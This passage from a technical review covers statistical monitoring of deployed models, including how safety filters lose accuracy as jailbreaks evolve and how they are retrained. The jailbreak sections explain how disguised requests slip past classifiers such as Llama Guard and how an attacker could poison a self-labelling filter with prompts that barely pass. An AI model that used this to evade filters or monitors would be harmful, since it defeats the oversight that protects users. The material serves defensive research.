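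The method works without a model of the data or a limit on harm, but it detects any change in the scores, including harmless ones. If a hospital starts treating more young patients, whose risk of sepsis is easier to predict, the errors get smaller and the ranks are no longer evenly spread. That can trigger an alarm even though the predictions have improved.

### How WATCH adapts to mild shifts

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to avoid such alarms by adjusting the ranking when the mix of inputs changes. WATCH runs two martingales side by side:

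1. One monitors only the inputs. When its wealth passes a threshold, the adjustment begins.
2. A classifier learns to tell new inputs from old ones. From its output, WATCH estimates how much more common each kind of input has become.
3. The second martingale ranks each new error against the old errors, giving more weight to old cases of the kinds that are now common.
4. If the errors are still unusual after this reweighting, WATCH raises an alarm.

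An alarm from the second martingale alone suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If both martingales react, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work, for example because almost none of a hospital's past patients resemble its new ones.

The researchers tested WATCH on a US survey of medical spending, changing the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases. The share of true values inside the model's prediction ranges stayed above its 90% target. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH didn't. The researchers also tested WATCH on photographs with altered brightness. It raised no alarm when the change was slight and more than half the images were untouched, but it did when the change was severe and affected 70% of them.

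They then changed the relation between inputs and outcomes and compared WATCH with the risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The table gives the average delay, in observations, over 200 runs. In the first two delay columns, the methods are allowed a 1% probability of ever raising a false alarm, and in the last two, they use restarts with an average run length of 20,000.

| Dataset | WATCH | Risk test | WATCH with restarts | Risk test with restarts |
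|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as the risk test without restarts, but restarts removed most of that advantage, and on the bike data the two were equally fast. An ordinary conformal martingale was also about as fast as WATCH, so reweighting reduces unnecessary alarms rather than speeding up detection. The comparison with the risk test is also slightly uneven, because a rank-based martingale can react to any change in the pattern of errors, while the risk test needs evidence that more predictions are failing.

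Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory, which had left out an assumption about how new observations may depend on the order of earlier ones. The correction doesn't affect the experiments.

A more serious drawback for safety is that reweighting can hide a rise in total harm. In the first section's example, growth in confidential requests alone raised the overall harm rate about ninefold. A martingale that ranked outcomes by harm and reweighted them in this way would raise no alarm, because it would count the extra harm as expected. A company that uses WATCH would therefore still need a separate test of the total risk.

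### Changes after a long quiet period

Conformal martingales have the same trouble with long safe periods as other betting methods. Many versions have a second problem because they add each new case to the pool used for ranking. After a change, the pool fills with cases from the new conditions, and such cases gradually stop looking strange.

Liu and colleagues build on a version that avoids this by always ranking against a fixed reference set. A finite reference set only approximates normal conditions, so the method deducts a small amount from the wealth with every bet to cover the possible error. This deduction keeps false alarms under control, but it also shrinks the wealth while conditions are normal. They add the restarts, which share one unit of money and limit this loss without any settings to tune.

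The new detector was compared with the earlier version on random numbers whose average rose by one standard deviation. The earlier version took a median of 24 observations to detect the change when it came at the start, and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. In the later case, the new detector caught 90% of the changes within 72 observations, while the earlier version needed 245 to catch as many.

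In a test with photographs, the detectors monitored an image classifier's uncertainty about each picture. When heavily distorted images followed 8,000 clean ones, the new detector took a median of 51 images to raise an alarm, and the earlier version took 245. Both stayed below the 5% false-alarm probability the researchers allowed, but an ordinary conformal martingale reached 10% in some of the tests with the largest reference set.

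This detector monitors a score calculated from the input, so it works without data on true outcomes. Its alarm therefore shows only that the inputs look different, not that anyone has been harmed.

### Monitoring harm without labels

*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that a monitor without true outcomes can detect more than changes in the mix of inputs, particularly under assumptions about what has stayed the same. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that categories become more or less common but the cases within each category look the same as before. Under that assumption, if the classifier from the previous section, which flags 90% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones, now flags 1.89% of all messages, then 1% of all messages must be harmful. The calculation fails if attackers change how harmful messages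 look.

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model on labelled data to predict from the input how large the first model's error will be. They then choose a cut-off for the predicted error so that as many truly large errors as possible are above it, while at most 20% of the cases above it are false flags. Once the system is in use, the monitor tracks the share of cases above the cut-off and raises an alarm when that share has clearly grown.

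The second model doesn't have to be accurate. In tests on four datasets, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the flags caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts in these tests, and 11% of its alarms were false. Putting the predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test detected 67% of the harmful shifts, with 41% false alarms.

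The researchers made those shifts by bringing back groups that were missing from the training data, which visibly changed the inputs. Real differences were harder to detect. The researchers trained models on 2014 census data from individual US states to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied the models to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, with 2% false alarms and an average delay of 427 observations. The simpler test detected only 1%.

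### When to trust a proxy for harm

Whether such a monitor is reliable depends on two kinds of mistake. Let F_t be the share of messages that a proxy flags at time t, A_t the share that it flags although they are harmless, and B_t the share that it misses although they are harmful. The true share of harmful messages is then

H_t = F_t − A_t + B_t.

Amoukou and colleagues' guarantee against false alarms assumes that wrong flags, A_t, do not become more common on average than they were in the labelled data. Suppose the proxy used to flag 1.1% of messages and wrongly flagged 1% of all messages. If it now flags 3% and the assumption holds, at least 2% of messages are harmful. But if customers have started writing about a harmless topic that the proxy wrongly flags, the assumption may fail, and the rise to 3% may not reflect any increase in harmful messages.

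The assumption places no limit on missed harm, B_t, which grows when the safety boundary moves and the inputs look the same. A proxy that reads only the inputs can't detect this change. In the email example, a proxy that flagged 1.1% of messages in March would also have flagged 1.1% in June, while the share of missed harm rose from almost zero to almost 99%. The monitor would have been useless, even though its guarantee against false alarms still held. Wrong flags would even have become rarer, because the flagged messages were now harmful too.

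To detect such a change, the company needs at least some true outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) returns to the test of average risk since deployment. The general idea of prediction-powered estimation is to apply a proxy to every case and correct it with a smaller sample of true outcomes:

estimated harm = average of s over all messages + average of (L − s) over the checked messages.

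Here s is 1 if the proxy flags a message and 0 otherwise, and L is 1 if the message did harm and 0 otherwise. If the company checks a random sample of messages, this estimate is right on average even when the proxy is bad. A good proxy makes the estimate more precise, so the company needs fewer checks. In June the first term would have been 1.1% and the second about 98.9%.

Reviewers have to find out where each message they check went instead of relying on the tool's confirmation. If they checked one message in 100 and entered the results in an e-detector with a threshold of a million, nine leaks in a row among the checked messages would trigger an alarm. By then the tool would have leaked about 900 messages.

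## Keeping safety filters current as attackers adapt

The proxy for harm in the previous section is often a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that screens a language model's prompts, its replies, or both. It gives each text a score, and the company blocks texts that score above a threshold. Developers typically train it on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, so it works best on texts that resemble those examples.

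A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model break its rules, often by disguising a forbidden request with an invented scenario or unusual notation. The disguise can also get the request past a safety filter. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of requests disguised in three different ways.

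A filter can start to miss more attacks even if it hasn't changed, because attackers abandon the wrappers it blocks and share the ones that get through. Suppose half of all attacks use a wrapper the filter blocks 99% of the time, and half use one it blocks 60% of the time. The filter misses 20.5% of attacks at first, and 40% once every attacker has switched to the second wrapper.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

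*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this decline on about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks were written by people, work in a single message and can be used with any harmful request.

The harmless prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, but the dates of most of the jailbreaks are simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are versions of some 75 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for the jailbreaks that worked. The researchers estimated each prompt's votes on each day from 188 archived copies of the site. They drew ten prompts a day. About half were chosen according to total votes, to imitate novices, and half according to recent gains in votes, to imitate people who follow the latest tricks. The other 900 or so jailbreaks came mainly from online forums, with their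 original dates. The data are therefore a reasonable model of how jailbreaks gain and lose popularity, but not a log of attacks on one system.

The researchers trained a filter on human-labeled data from the first month and did not update it. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless prompts by mistake, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They also tried retraining the filter every week. When people labelled every new prompt, it missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2% for the fixed filter. But labelling every prompt by hand is too expensive in practice, so they tested self-labelling. Each week the current filter labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data, treating those labels as correct. This filter also missed 0.3%, without any human labels after the first month.

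Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. A new one usually resembled an older one closely enough for the filter to recognise it, and training on it helped the filter recognise the next variation.

### When a filter learns from its own mistakes

Under self-labelling, every jailbreak that the filter misses enters the training data as an example of a safe prompt. Retraining may correct these errors or reinforce them, depending on how many similar prompts the filter got right. Suppose 100 jailbreaks use a new wrapper, and retraining gives the whole group its most common label. The next version will catch all 100 if the current filter catches 90, but none if it catches only 14. Real training has the same tendency but is less abrupt.

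The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed when the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts.

| Setup | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
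| One month of initial labels, smaller model | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| One month of initial labels, only the final layer trained | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

In three of the five setups, the filter trained on its own labels did worse than one that was never updated. Most of these figures come from single runs, and the result for the fixed filter in the first row has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the small differences may be due to chance. The gap between self-labelling and human labels is harder to attribute to chance. Good results seem to require a strong starting filter, a fairly large model and frequent retraining.

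Retraining only on the half of the data the filter was least certain about didn't help either. The retrained filter missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the fixed filter.

A blind spot of this kind also doesn't show up in the filter's own records. If a company measures the filter against labels that the filter produced, it will find almost no errors. So people have to check some of the prompts that the filter let through, and missed jailbreaks may be very rare among them. If one in 10,000 is a jailbreak, a reviewer who picks prompts at random will read 10,000 on average to find one.

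Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the filter or adapt to it. An attacker who knew that the filter trained on its own verdicts could send many prompts that barely passed, and the filter would then train on each one as an example of a safe prompt. The experiment shows that self-labelling can keep up with gradual changes in prompts, but it doesn't test this kind of deliberate poisoning.

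### Detecting jailbreaks by their effects

The filter failed badly on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that weren't in its data. Among attacks that had obtained a harmful reply, it caught only 14% of one kind and 10% of the other. For such cases, the researchers built an "active monitor", which tests what a prompt can do:

1. A moderation program checks the model's replies. Only prompts that produced a harmful reply go any further.
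2. A language model separates the wrapper from the request inside it.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the wrapper, each involving a different kind of harm, and sends them to a model that would normally refuse them.
4. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports the wrapper as a jailbreak.

The last step distinguishes a reusable jailbreak from a prompt that got only one bad answer. The monitor needs no training or labelled jailbreaks. It caught 79% of one unfamiliar kind of attack and 51% of the other. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

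It works only after the model has replied, so it can't protect against the first use of a new jailbreak. Some of its false alarms came from harmless texts containing words such as "wound" or "abuse". Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find possible new threats for human analysts, who could then add confirmed examples to the filter's training data. That would supply correct labels where self-labelling is most likely to go wrong.

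### What a change in scores reveals

A cheaper kind of monitor uses only the scores that the filter already produces. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a sample from normal traffic. It calculates

D = the largest value, over all scores s, of |F_recent(s) − F_normal(s)|,

where F(s) is the share of texts that score s or less. If 5% of normal texts score above 0.5 and 40% of recent ones do, D is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold set from streams in which nothing had changed.

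The main experiment had 800 test cells, one for every combination of four classifiers, five types of shift, 20 random seeds and two window lengths. The shifts were rephrased requests, mixed-language requests, long texts containing a harmful passage, real jailbreaks from public collections, and prompts with machine-optimised endings. Each cell had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of the new type.

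The monitor passed in 694 of 800 cells, or 86.8%. To pass, it had to raise its first alarm after the change and raise none on a matching stream with no change, which Leong calls "control-validated detection". With the shorter window, it took 39.7 prompts on average to detect the change. The monitor never missed a change. All 106 failures involved a false alarm, either before the change or on the matching stream.

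Detection speed depended on the combination of classifier and shift. On rephrased requests, the average delay was 28 prompts for a small classifier called DeBERTa and 86 for Google's much larger ShieldGemma. On prompts with machine-optimised endings, detection was faster with ShieldGemma's scores, taking 28 prompts compared with 37 for DeBERTa. A company therefore can't assume that a delay measured on one classifier will apply to another.

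Leong's main caveat is that the experiment tests whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The stream went from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a classifier that correctly gave the harmful prompts high scores would also have triggered the alarm. In the test with long texts, the software cut each text to its first 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 texts. The monitor still raised alarms, but for most of the 300 texts it was reacting to the harmless material around the missing passage.

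The change that matters most to a company may not show up in the scores. In a small additional test, Leong used 22 harmful prompts that attackers' software had altered until DeBERTa scored them as safe. The monitor of DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs because, as described earlier, a monitor can't detect a change that leaves its data looking the same.

The sudden switch to harmful prompts also makes detection look easier than it would be in practice, where attacks are usually a small part of the traffic. In a simulation, the sliding window detected changes reliably only when at least 20% of the texts were of the new type. CUSUM could detect a share of 4%, but only after about 930 texts. The sliding window's false-alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless traffic came from five sources, such as fiction and computer code. Resetting the threshold on similarly mixed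 traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Two runs of CUSUM on such traffic gave contradictory results, so its advantage remains uncertain.

### A repair that failed silently

After an alarm, Leong's system tried to adapt without new labels, using a conformal method. For each text, it produced a set of possible labels that should contain the true one 90% of the time. When the set contained both labels or neither, the system declined to classify the text. To adjust the sets to new traffic, it reweighted its old labelled examples, much as WATCH does. The weights came from a simple classifier that learned to tell old texts from new ones using the long list of numbers that represents each text in the safety classifier.

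Each list contained between 768 and 4,096 numbers, which was too many for only about 500 texts. When there are more numbers per text than texts, a straight-line rule can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the groups are random. The simple classifier therefore scored every old example as completely unlike the new traffic. Every weight fell to the allowed minimum of 0.1, and because the weights were all equal, the reweighting did nothing.

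This happened for three of the four classifiers, and the system gave no error message. A common health check, the effective sample size, even gave a perfect result of 300 out of 300. It estimates how many examples are contributing, using the formula (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each example, and it is highest when all weights are equal.

Leong then reduced each list to 32 numbers using principal component analysis, which summarises a list by the few combinations of numbers that vary most. The classifier could no longer separate the groups perfectly, and the weights became informative. On real jailbreaks, the share of Llama Guard's label sets that contained the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, and ShieldGemma's rose from 69% to 89.5%. With 128 numbers, both failed again. Leong didn't try this fix on the other shifts. The old examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful,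 so these results don't show how the method would perform on ordinary mixed traffic.

### Retraining within a day

Since automatic adjustment is unreliable, companies usually have to change the filter itself. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how the security company Sangfor updates a filter in commercial use. They distinguish familiar harm in a new form, such as a forbidden request written in classical Chinese, from new harm in an ordinary form, such as a request for help with gambling that the filter was never trained to block.

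When staff confirm a threat, they supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The system checks these, keeps all the ones that are difficult for the current filter and some of the easy ones, and trains a new version of the filter. It starts from the original base model each time and includes the examples from every earlier round, so that the new version can still detect older threats.

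The harmless examples are as important as the harmful ones. Before its update, Sangfor's filter caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. After the update, it blocked under 2% of the harmless prompts and still caught about 98% of the harmful ones. On gambling, the old filter instead missed too many harmful requests, catching only 43% of them, while the new one caught 99%.

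An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before anyone noticed the threat, which may be much longer. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language with little available text, because the models that write the training examples were weak in that language. Sangfor requires a person to confirm each threat, partly to stop attackers from feeding the system false examples.

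*DARWIN* (2026) tries to anticipate attackers by continuously training its filter on jailbreaks from a program that keeps developing new ones. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe texts across nine benchmarks.

### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how few examples a filter update needs, starting with just one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example, with different harmful requests, and the researchers trained an existing filter on them.

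The success rate then fell by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions of the strategies, which the researchers had kept out of training. Much of this improvement came from training on the variations. Averaged over both tests, 12% of attacks succeeded when the filter trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% when it also trained on all the variations. Text-matching rules also worked well against familiar attacks, but much less well against the altered ones.

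Rapid response depends on someone finding the first successful jailbreak soon after it appears. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can do great damage. It suits cases where an attacker needs many answers, because the company can then block the jailbreak before much harm is done.

A company can also correct a filter's verdicts without changing the filter. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds small statistical models that use the filter's internal values to estimate whether each verdict conflicts with the company's policy. If a conflict is more likely than not, the system reverses the verdict. It uses separate models for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict always misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict always blocks something harmless.

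Each of 100 simulated episodes added a new category of harm to the traffic and updated the correction models after an alarm. In 79 episodes, the system met its earlier standard to within five percentage points after people had labelled a median of 600 texts. Calling these updates "repairs" may overstate the success, because only 44 of the 79 accepted updates caught more harmful texts than the version they replaced. In some of the other episodes, there may have been little to repair.

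### Filters that read the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a written policy and the text to judge, and give a verdict with their reasoning. A company can change the policy without retraining the model, whereas an ordinary classifier has to infer the rules from labelled examples. *SingGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to images as well as text. It has a standard list of more than 80 types of risk, which a company can narrow, expand or replace with its own rules each time it uses the model.

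OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was 46.3% accurate on a test that applied several policies at once. The general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and a tool that OpenAI uses internally scored 52.2%. An answer counts as correct only if the model is right about every policy, so with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score only about 47%.

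OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a model that reads a policy, and that reading a policy for every text is slow and expensive. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select some of the texts that its larger, internal policy-reading model examines. This saves money, but a jailbreak that fools the small classifier may never reach the larger model, so the small one still needs regular updates.

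### New wording or a new definition of harm

Piet and colleagues assume that a prompt's correct label never changes. This is reasonable when attackers change only their wording. A request for help with a weapon is as harmful in classical Chinese as in plain English, so the old labels remain valid and the filter needs examples of the new wording, which retraining and rapid response provide. Rewriting the policy adds little because it already forbids the request, although a model that reasons about the text may be better at recognizing the reworded request.

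When the definition of harm changes, some old labels become wrong. If a manufacturer recalls a medicine, a message recommending it may be harmless one day and harmful the next. A self-labelling filter would keep classifying such messages as safe and adding them to its training data every week. Rapid response could generate examples of the newly forbidden message, but these would contradict the old examples until someone relabelled or removed them. If the filter reads a written policy, the company can add a sentence about the medicine and apply it to the next message. The company should still test the new wording, because a badly written rule could also block warnings about the recall.

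Sandoval and Topcu's method can handle some changes of this kind too. They added a rule that an assistant must not agree to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two filters whose training had not covered this rule came within 1.8 percentage points of their performance on familiar rules. Unlike a filter that reads the policy, though, the method first needed people or another model to label examples under the new policy.

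A company could also combine the approaches by using a policy-reading model to relabel its stored examples and then training a small filter on them. The filter would need little enough computation to screen every message, but it would copy any mistakes in the new labels, so people would need to check a sample of those labels before training it.

All these methods depend on someone noticing that the policy is out of date. Sangfor's system looks for groups of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the filter's training data, and staff decide whether each group represents a new kind of harm. This can reveal a new topic, such as gambling, but it wouldn't reveal the recall of a medicine that users were already discussing, because the new messages would look like the old ones.

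## Learning which actions are safe when only the chosen action gives evidence

A system that learns from its own results sees only what followed the action it took. If it blocks a message, for example, it doesn't see what would have happened had it sent the message. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler who plays one machine learns nothing about the others. In a bandit problem, a learner picks one of K actions in each of T rounds and sees only that action's result. With full feedback, it would see the result of every action.

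### What a ban hides

Suppose a company bans a leaky tool and the developer then repairs it. The agent's records can't show the repair because the agent no longer uses the tool, so to find out, somebody has to use it while it may still be leaking.

With the alarm threshold from the earlier CUSUM example, detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.1% takes about 2,050 uses. Those uses cause about two harms if the repair worked and about 20 if it didn't, a risk the company chose to take.

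Because the agent gets evidence only about the actions it chooses, some mistakes last much longer than others. If it wrongly treats a tool as safe, it keeps using the tool and eventually collects evidence of the error. If it bans a tool after a false alarm, it can't collect the evidence that would overturn the ban. An agent that bans whatever looks harmful and never retests anything will gradually lose tools, some of them through bad luck.

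A permitted tool that the agent rarely uses can also become harmful without being noticed. The agent has no recent evidence about the tool, so the first sign may be the harm it causes the next time the agent uses it.

### Two algorithms that watch for changes

Researchers developed bandit algorithms for changing conditions mainly to earn more reward, for example by showing people news articles they will click on. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2018), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, combined a standard bandit method, UCB, with the CUSUM detector. Their algorithm, CUSUM-UCB, works like this:

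1. It gives each action an optimistic score, the action's average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and usually picks the action with the highest score. The bonus is √(ln n / N), where N is the number of times it has tried this action and n is the number of times it has tried all of them.
2. With a small probability α, it ignores the scores and picks an action at random. This is forced exploration.
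3. It runs a separate detector for each action. The detector averages the action's first rewards, then uses two CUSUM sums to look for a later rise or fall.
4. When a detector raises an alarm, the algorithm erases that action's record and learns about it afresh.

With the bonus alone, the algorithm very rarely retries a poor action. Suppose that after 10,000 rounds it has tried one action 9,900 times, with an average reward of 0.8, and another 100 times, with an average of 0.5. If the averages stay the same, the second action's score doesn't reach the first's until about round 27,000. A detector for the second action would get one new observation in about 17,000 rounds, which is why Liu and colleagues added the random choices.

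In a test on click records from Yahoo's front page, with five articles to choose from, CUSUM-UCB's regret grew roughly in proportion to T^0.69, where T is the number of rounds. Regret is the reward lost compared with always picking the article that was best at the time. Three methods that discard or discount old data, or restart on a fixed timetable, had regret that grew in proportion to T, so their average loss per round did not shrink. With 100 articles, the exponent for CUSUM-UCB rose to 0.85, which makes sense because the same amount of exploration had to cover many more actions.

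CUSUM-UCB has to know in advance how small a change it should detect, and its best settings depend on how many changes will occur. GLR-klUCB, which Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, needs neither. It has the same four parts:

1. An action's optimistic score is the highest average reward that is still plausible given its results so far.
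2. Exploration follows a timetable. With ten actions and an exploration rate of 1%, the algorithm goes through all ten once every 1,000 rounds.
3. After each round, it applies the generalized likelihood ratio test to the action it has just used. The test estimates the rates before and after a possible change from the data.
4. After an alarm, it erases either that action's record (a local restart) or every record (a global restart). Each restart also raises the exploration rate, since frequent changes call for more checking.

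Besson and colleagues also found mistakes in the published CUSUM-UCB analysis, which applies a standard inequality to a random number of observations. The algorithm may still perform as well as claimed, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

### The price of trying everything

A 1% exploration rate is realistic. The formula that Besson and colleagues recommend gives about 1.2% for ten actions and a million rounds, if its adjustable constant is 1.

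An algorithm that explores at random in 1% of rounds tries each unused action about once in 1,000 rounds. A detector that needs 100 observations of an action therefore takes about 100,000 rounds to detect a change in it, which is more than three months for an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day. Over that period, the nine unused actions are tried about 900 times in total. If each trial has a 50% chance of hurting someone, about 450 people are hurt to test whether any of these actions has improved.

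More exploration shortens the delay but increases the number of trials. Suppose one banned action becomes useful at the start of a stretch of L rounds. Let c be the average cost of an exploratory round, d the cost of each round in which the action goes unused, and n the number of observations the detector needs. The total cost is then

α·c·L + d·n·K/α,

which is lowest when α = √(n·K·d / (c·L)). At that rate, the total is 2·√(n·K·c·d·L), so it grows with the square root of the time. Square roots appear throughout this theory for much the same reason.

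When the only loss is a click, c and d are about equal. With ten actions, 100 observations and a million rounds, the best exploration rate is about 3%, and the total loss is about 63,000 clicks, compared with a million if the learner never explores. If an exploratory round does 250 times as much harm as a round of delay, the total harm at even the best rate equals a million rounds of delay, the same as never exploring. If the ratio is higher still, the learner does better to leave the action banned. A single leaked customer database could easily do far more harm than 250 slow deliveries, and the people it harms may not be the ones who benefit from the faster tool.

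Exploring less during quiet periods helps, but it can slow the detection of later changes. In *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024), the gap between rounds of exploration grows with the time since the last alarm, so the algorithm doesn't need to know how many changes to expect. With ten actions and the tuning constant set to 1, it tries each action about 200 times in the first million quiet rounds. A detector that then needs 100 new observations of an action has to wait another 1.25 million rounds.

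No algorithm can avoid this trade-off in general. Besson and colleagues cite a result by Garivier and Moulines that if an algorithm has regret R over T rounds on a problem that never changes, its regret is at least a constant times T/R on some similar problem with at most two changes. An algorithm that almost never tries bad actions has a small R, but it also fails to detect when one of them becomes the best.

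There are two exceptions. If all actions change at the same moment, the learner can detect the change from the actions it already uses. If actions can only get worse, it never needs to retry a bad one. A company that worries only about tools turning harmful is close to the second case, so it can monitor the tools in use without retesting banned ones. It needs to explore only when it wants to lift a ban.

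### Exploring within a budget

*Safety Aware Changepoint Detection for Piecewise i.i.d. Bandits* (Mukherjee, 2022) limits exploration with a budget. The learner has a default action that experts trust, and its total reward must never fall below a set share of what the default would have earned. When its past rewards leave enough margin for a loss, it may pick the action with the highest optimistic score. Otherwise it uses the default. After it detects a change, it erases its records and resets the budget to zero.

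This method treats a learner as safe if it earns at least a set share of what the default action would have earned. Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and the learner must keep 90% of that. After 1,000 rounds of the default, it can play about 110 rounds that earn nothing and still meet the requirement. This is a sensible rule for a company that sells advertising. It is unsuitable if each of those 110 rounds could expose somebody's medical records, because 1,000 earlier good rounds would not justify that risk.

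It is better to get evidence about a dangerous action without using it on real people. Liu and colleagues note that an older method by Yu and Mannor achieved regret proportional to the number of changes times log T, rather than √T, where T is the number of rounds, because it also received information about actions it hadn't chosen. For a million rounds, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000. Running a banned tool on a disposable computer with invented data, as Zenity Labs did with agent skills, provides this kind of information about unchosen actions, though, as described earlier, the test may not trigger the harmful behaviour.

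### EXP3 and the best fixed action

The algorithms so far assume that conditions change only a few times and stay the same in between. Adversarial bandit theory drops this assumption and lets an opponent set the result of every action in every round. Its best-known algorithm is EXP3, which *Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) describes as a form of mirror descent, a general method for adjusting probabilities step by step. Suppose each action has a loss between 0 and 1, and let x_t(a) be the probability of picking action a in round t.

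1. The algorithm draws an action from these probabilities and sees its cost, f.
2. It estimates the chosen action's cost as f / x_t(a) and every other action's cost as zero.
3. It multiplies the chosen action's weight by exp(−η·f / x_t(a)), where η sets the speed of learning, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Dividing by the probability corrects for how rarely the algorithm picks an action. If it picks an action 10% of the time and the action's loss is always 1, the estimate is 10 in about one round out of ten and 0 in the others, which averages to 1. The probabilities never reach zero, so EXP3 keeps trying every action occasionally, including harmful ones.

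The usual benchmark for EXP3 is the best single action in hindsight. Over T rounds, its regret against that benchmark grows roughly with √T, whatever the opponent does. But when the safety boundary moves, every fixed action may be bad. Suppose that, over a million rounds, one tool leaks in every round of the first half and another in every round of the second. Using either tool throughout would cause 500,000 leaks. A learner could leak just as often and have no regret, although switching once at the right moment would have prevented every leak. A variant called EXP3.S uses a better benchmark, the best sequence of actions with a given number of switches. According to Besson and colleagues, its regret grows roughly with √(NT), where N is the number of stretches between switches.

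In both versions, harm only lowers the reward, so enough useful work can make up for it. Constrained bandits measure harm separately from reward. Each action has a reward and a violation, g, which is positive if the action exceeds the safety limit and negative if it stays below the limit. The learner should keep both regret and total violation low. Theorists usually require both to be "sublinear", meaning that they grow more slowly than T, so their averages per round shrink towards zero.

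### Why no learner can always manage both

If the violations can change arbitrarily, no learner can guarantee both. A short proof needs only two actions. Action A pays 1 in every round, and action B pays 0 and has a violation of exactly 0. For the first T/2 rounds, A has a violation of 1. After that, there are two possibilities:

- In the first world, A has a violation of −1 in every remaining round.
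- In the second world, A goes on having a violation of 1.

The benchmark is the best fixed strategy whose violations add up to zero or less over all T rounds. In the first world, always using A meets this limit because its violations in the two halves cancel out, and its total reward is T. In the second world, any use of A breaks the limit, so the benchmark is to always use B, for a total reward of zero.

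Let m be the average number of times the learner uses A in the first half. The two worlds are identical until then, so m is the same in both. In the first world, the learner earns at most m + T/2, so its regret is at least T/2 − m. In the second world, its violation is at least m, because nothing later can reduce it. Therefore

regret in the first world + violation in the second world ≥ T/2,

and at least one of them is T/4 or more. In a million rounds, the learner either loses at least 250,000 units of reward in the first world or exceeds the limit by at least 250,000 in the second. Bandit feedback isn't to blame, since the argument still works if the learner sees the results of both actions in every round. The learner fails because it has to decide whether to use A before it can know if the violations are temporary.

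The result comes from *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009), which proves it differently. In that paper's game, the cautious action has a violation of −1, so the learner can use it to offset earlier violations. A learner could pass the two-world test there by using the rewarding action for the whole first half, then switching to the cautious one for the second half if the violations continued.

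Mannor and colleagues therefore needed an opponent that reacts to the learner. The opponent makes the rewarding action violate the limit until the learner has used the cautious action in at least a quarter of all rounds so far. It then makes the rewarding action safe for equally long, and starts again. At the end of each cycle, always using the rewarding action would have met the limit on average and earned 1 per round, while the learner has earned at most 7/8. If the learner never uses the cautious action often enough to end the unsafe phase, it exceeds the limit by more than 0.5 per round on average, forever.

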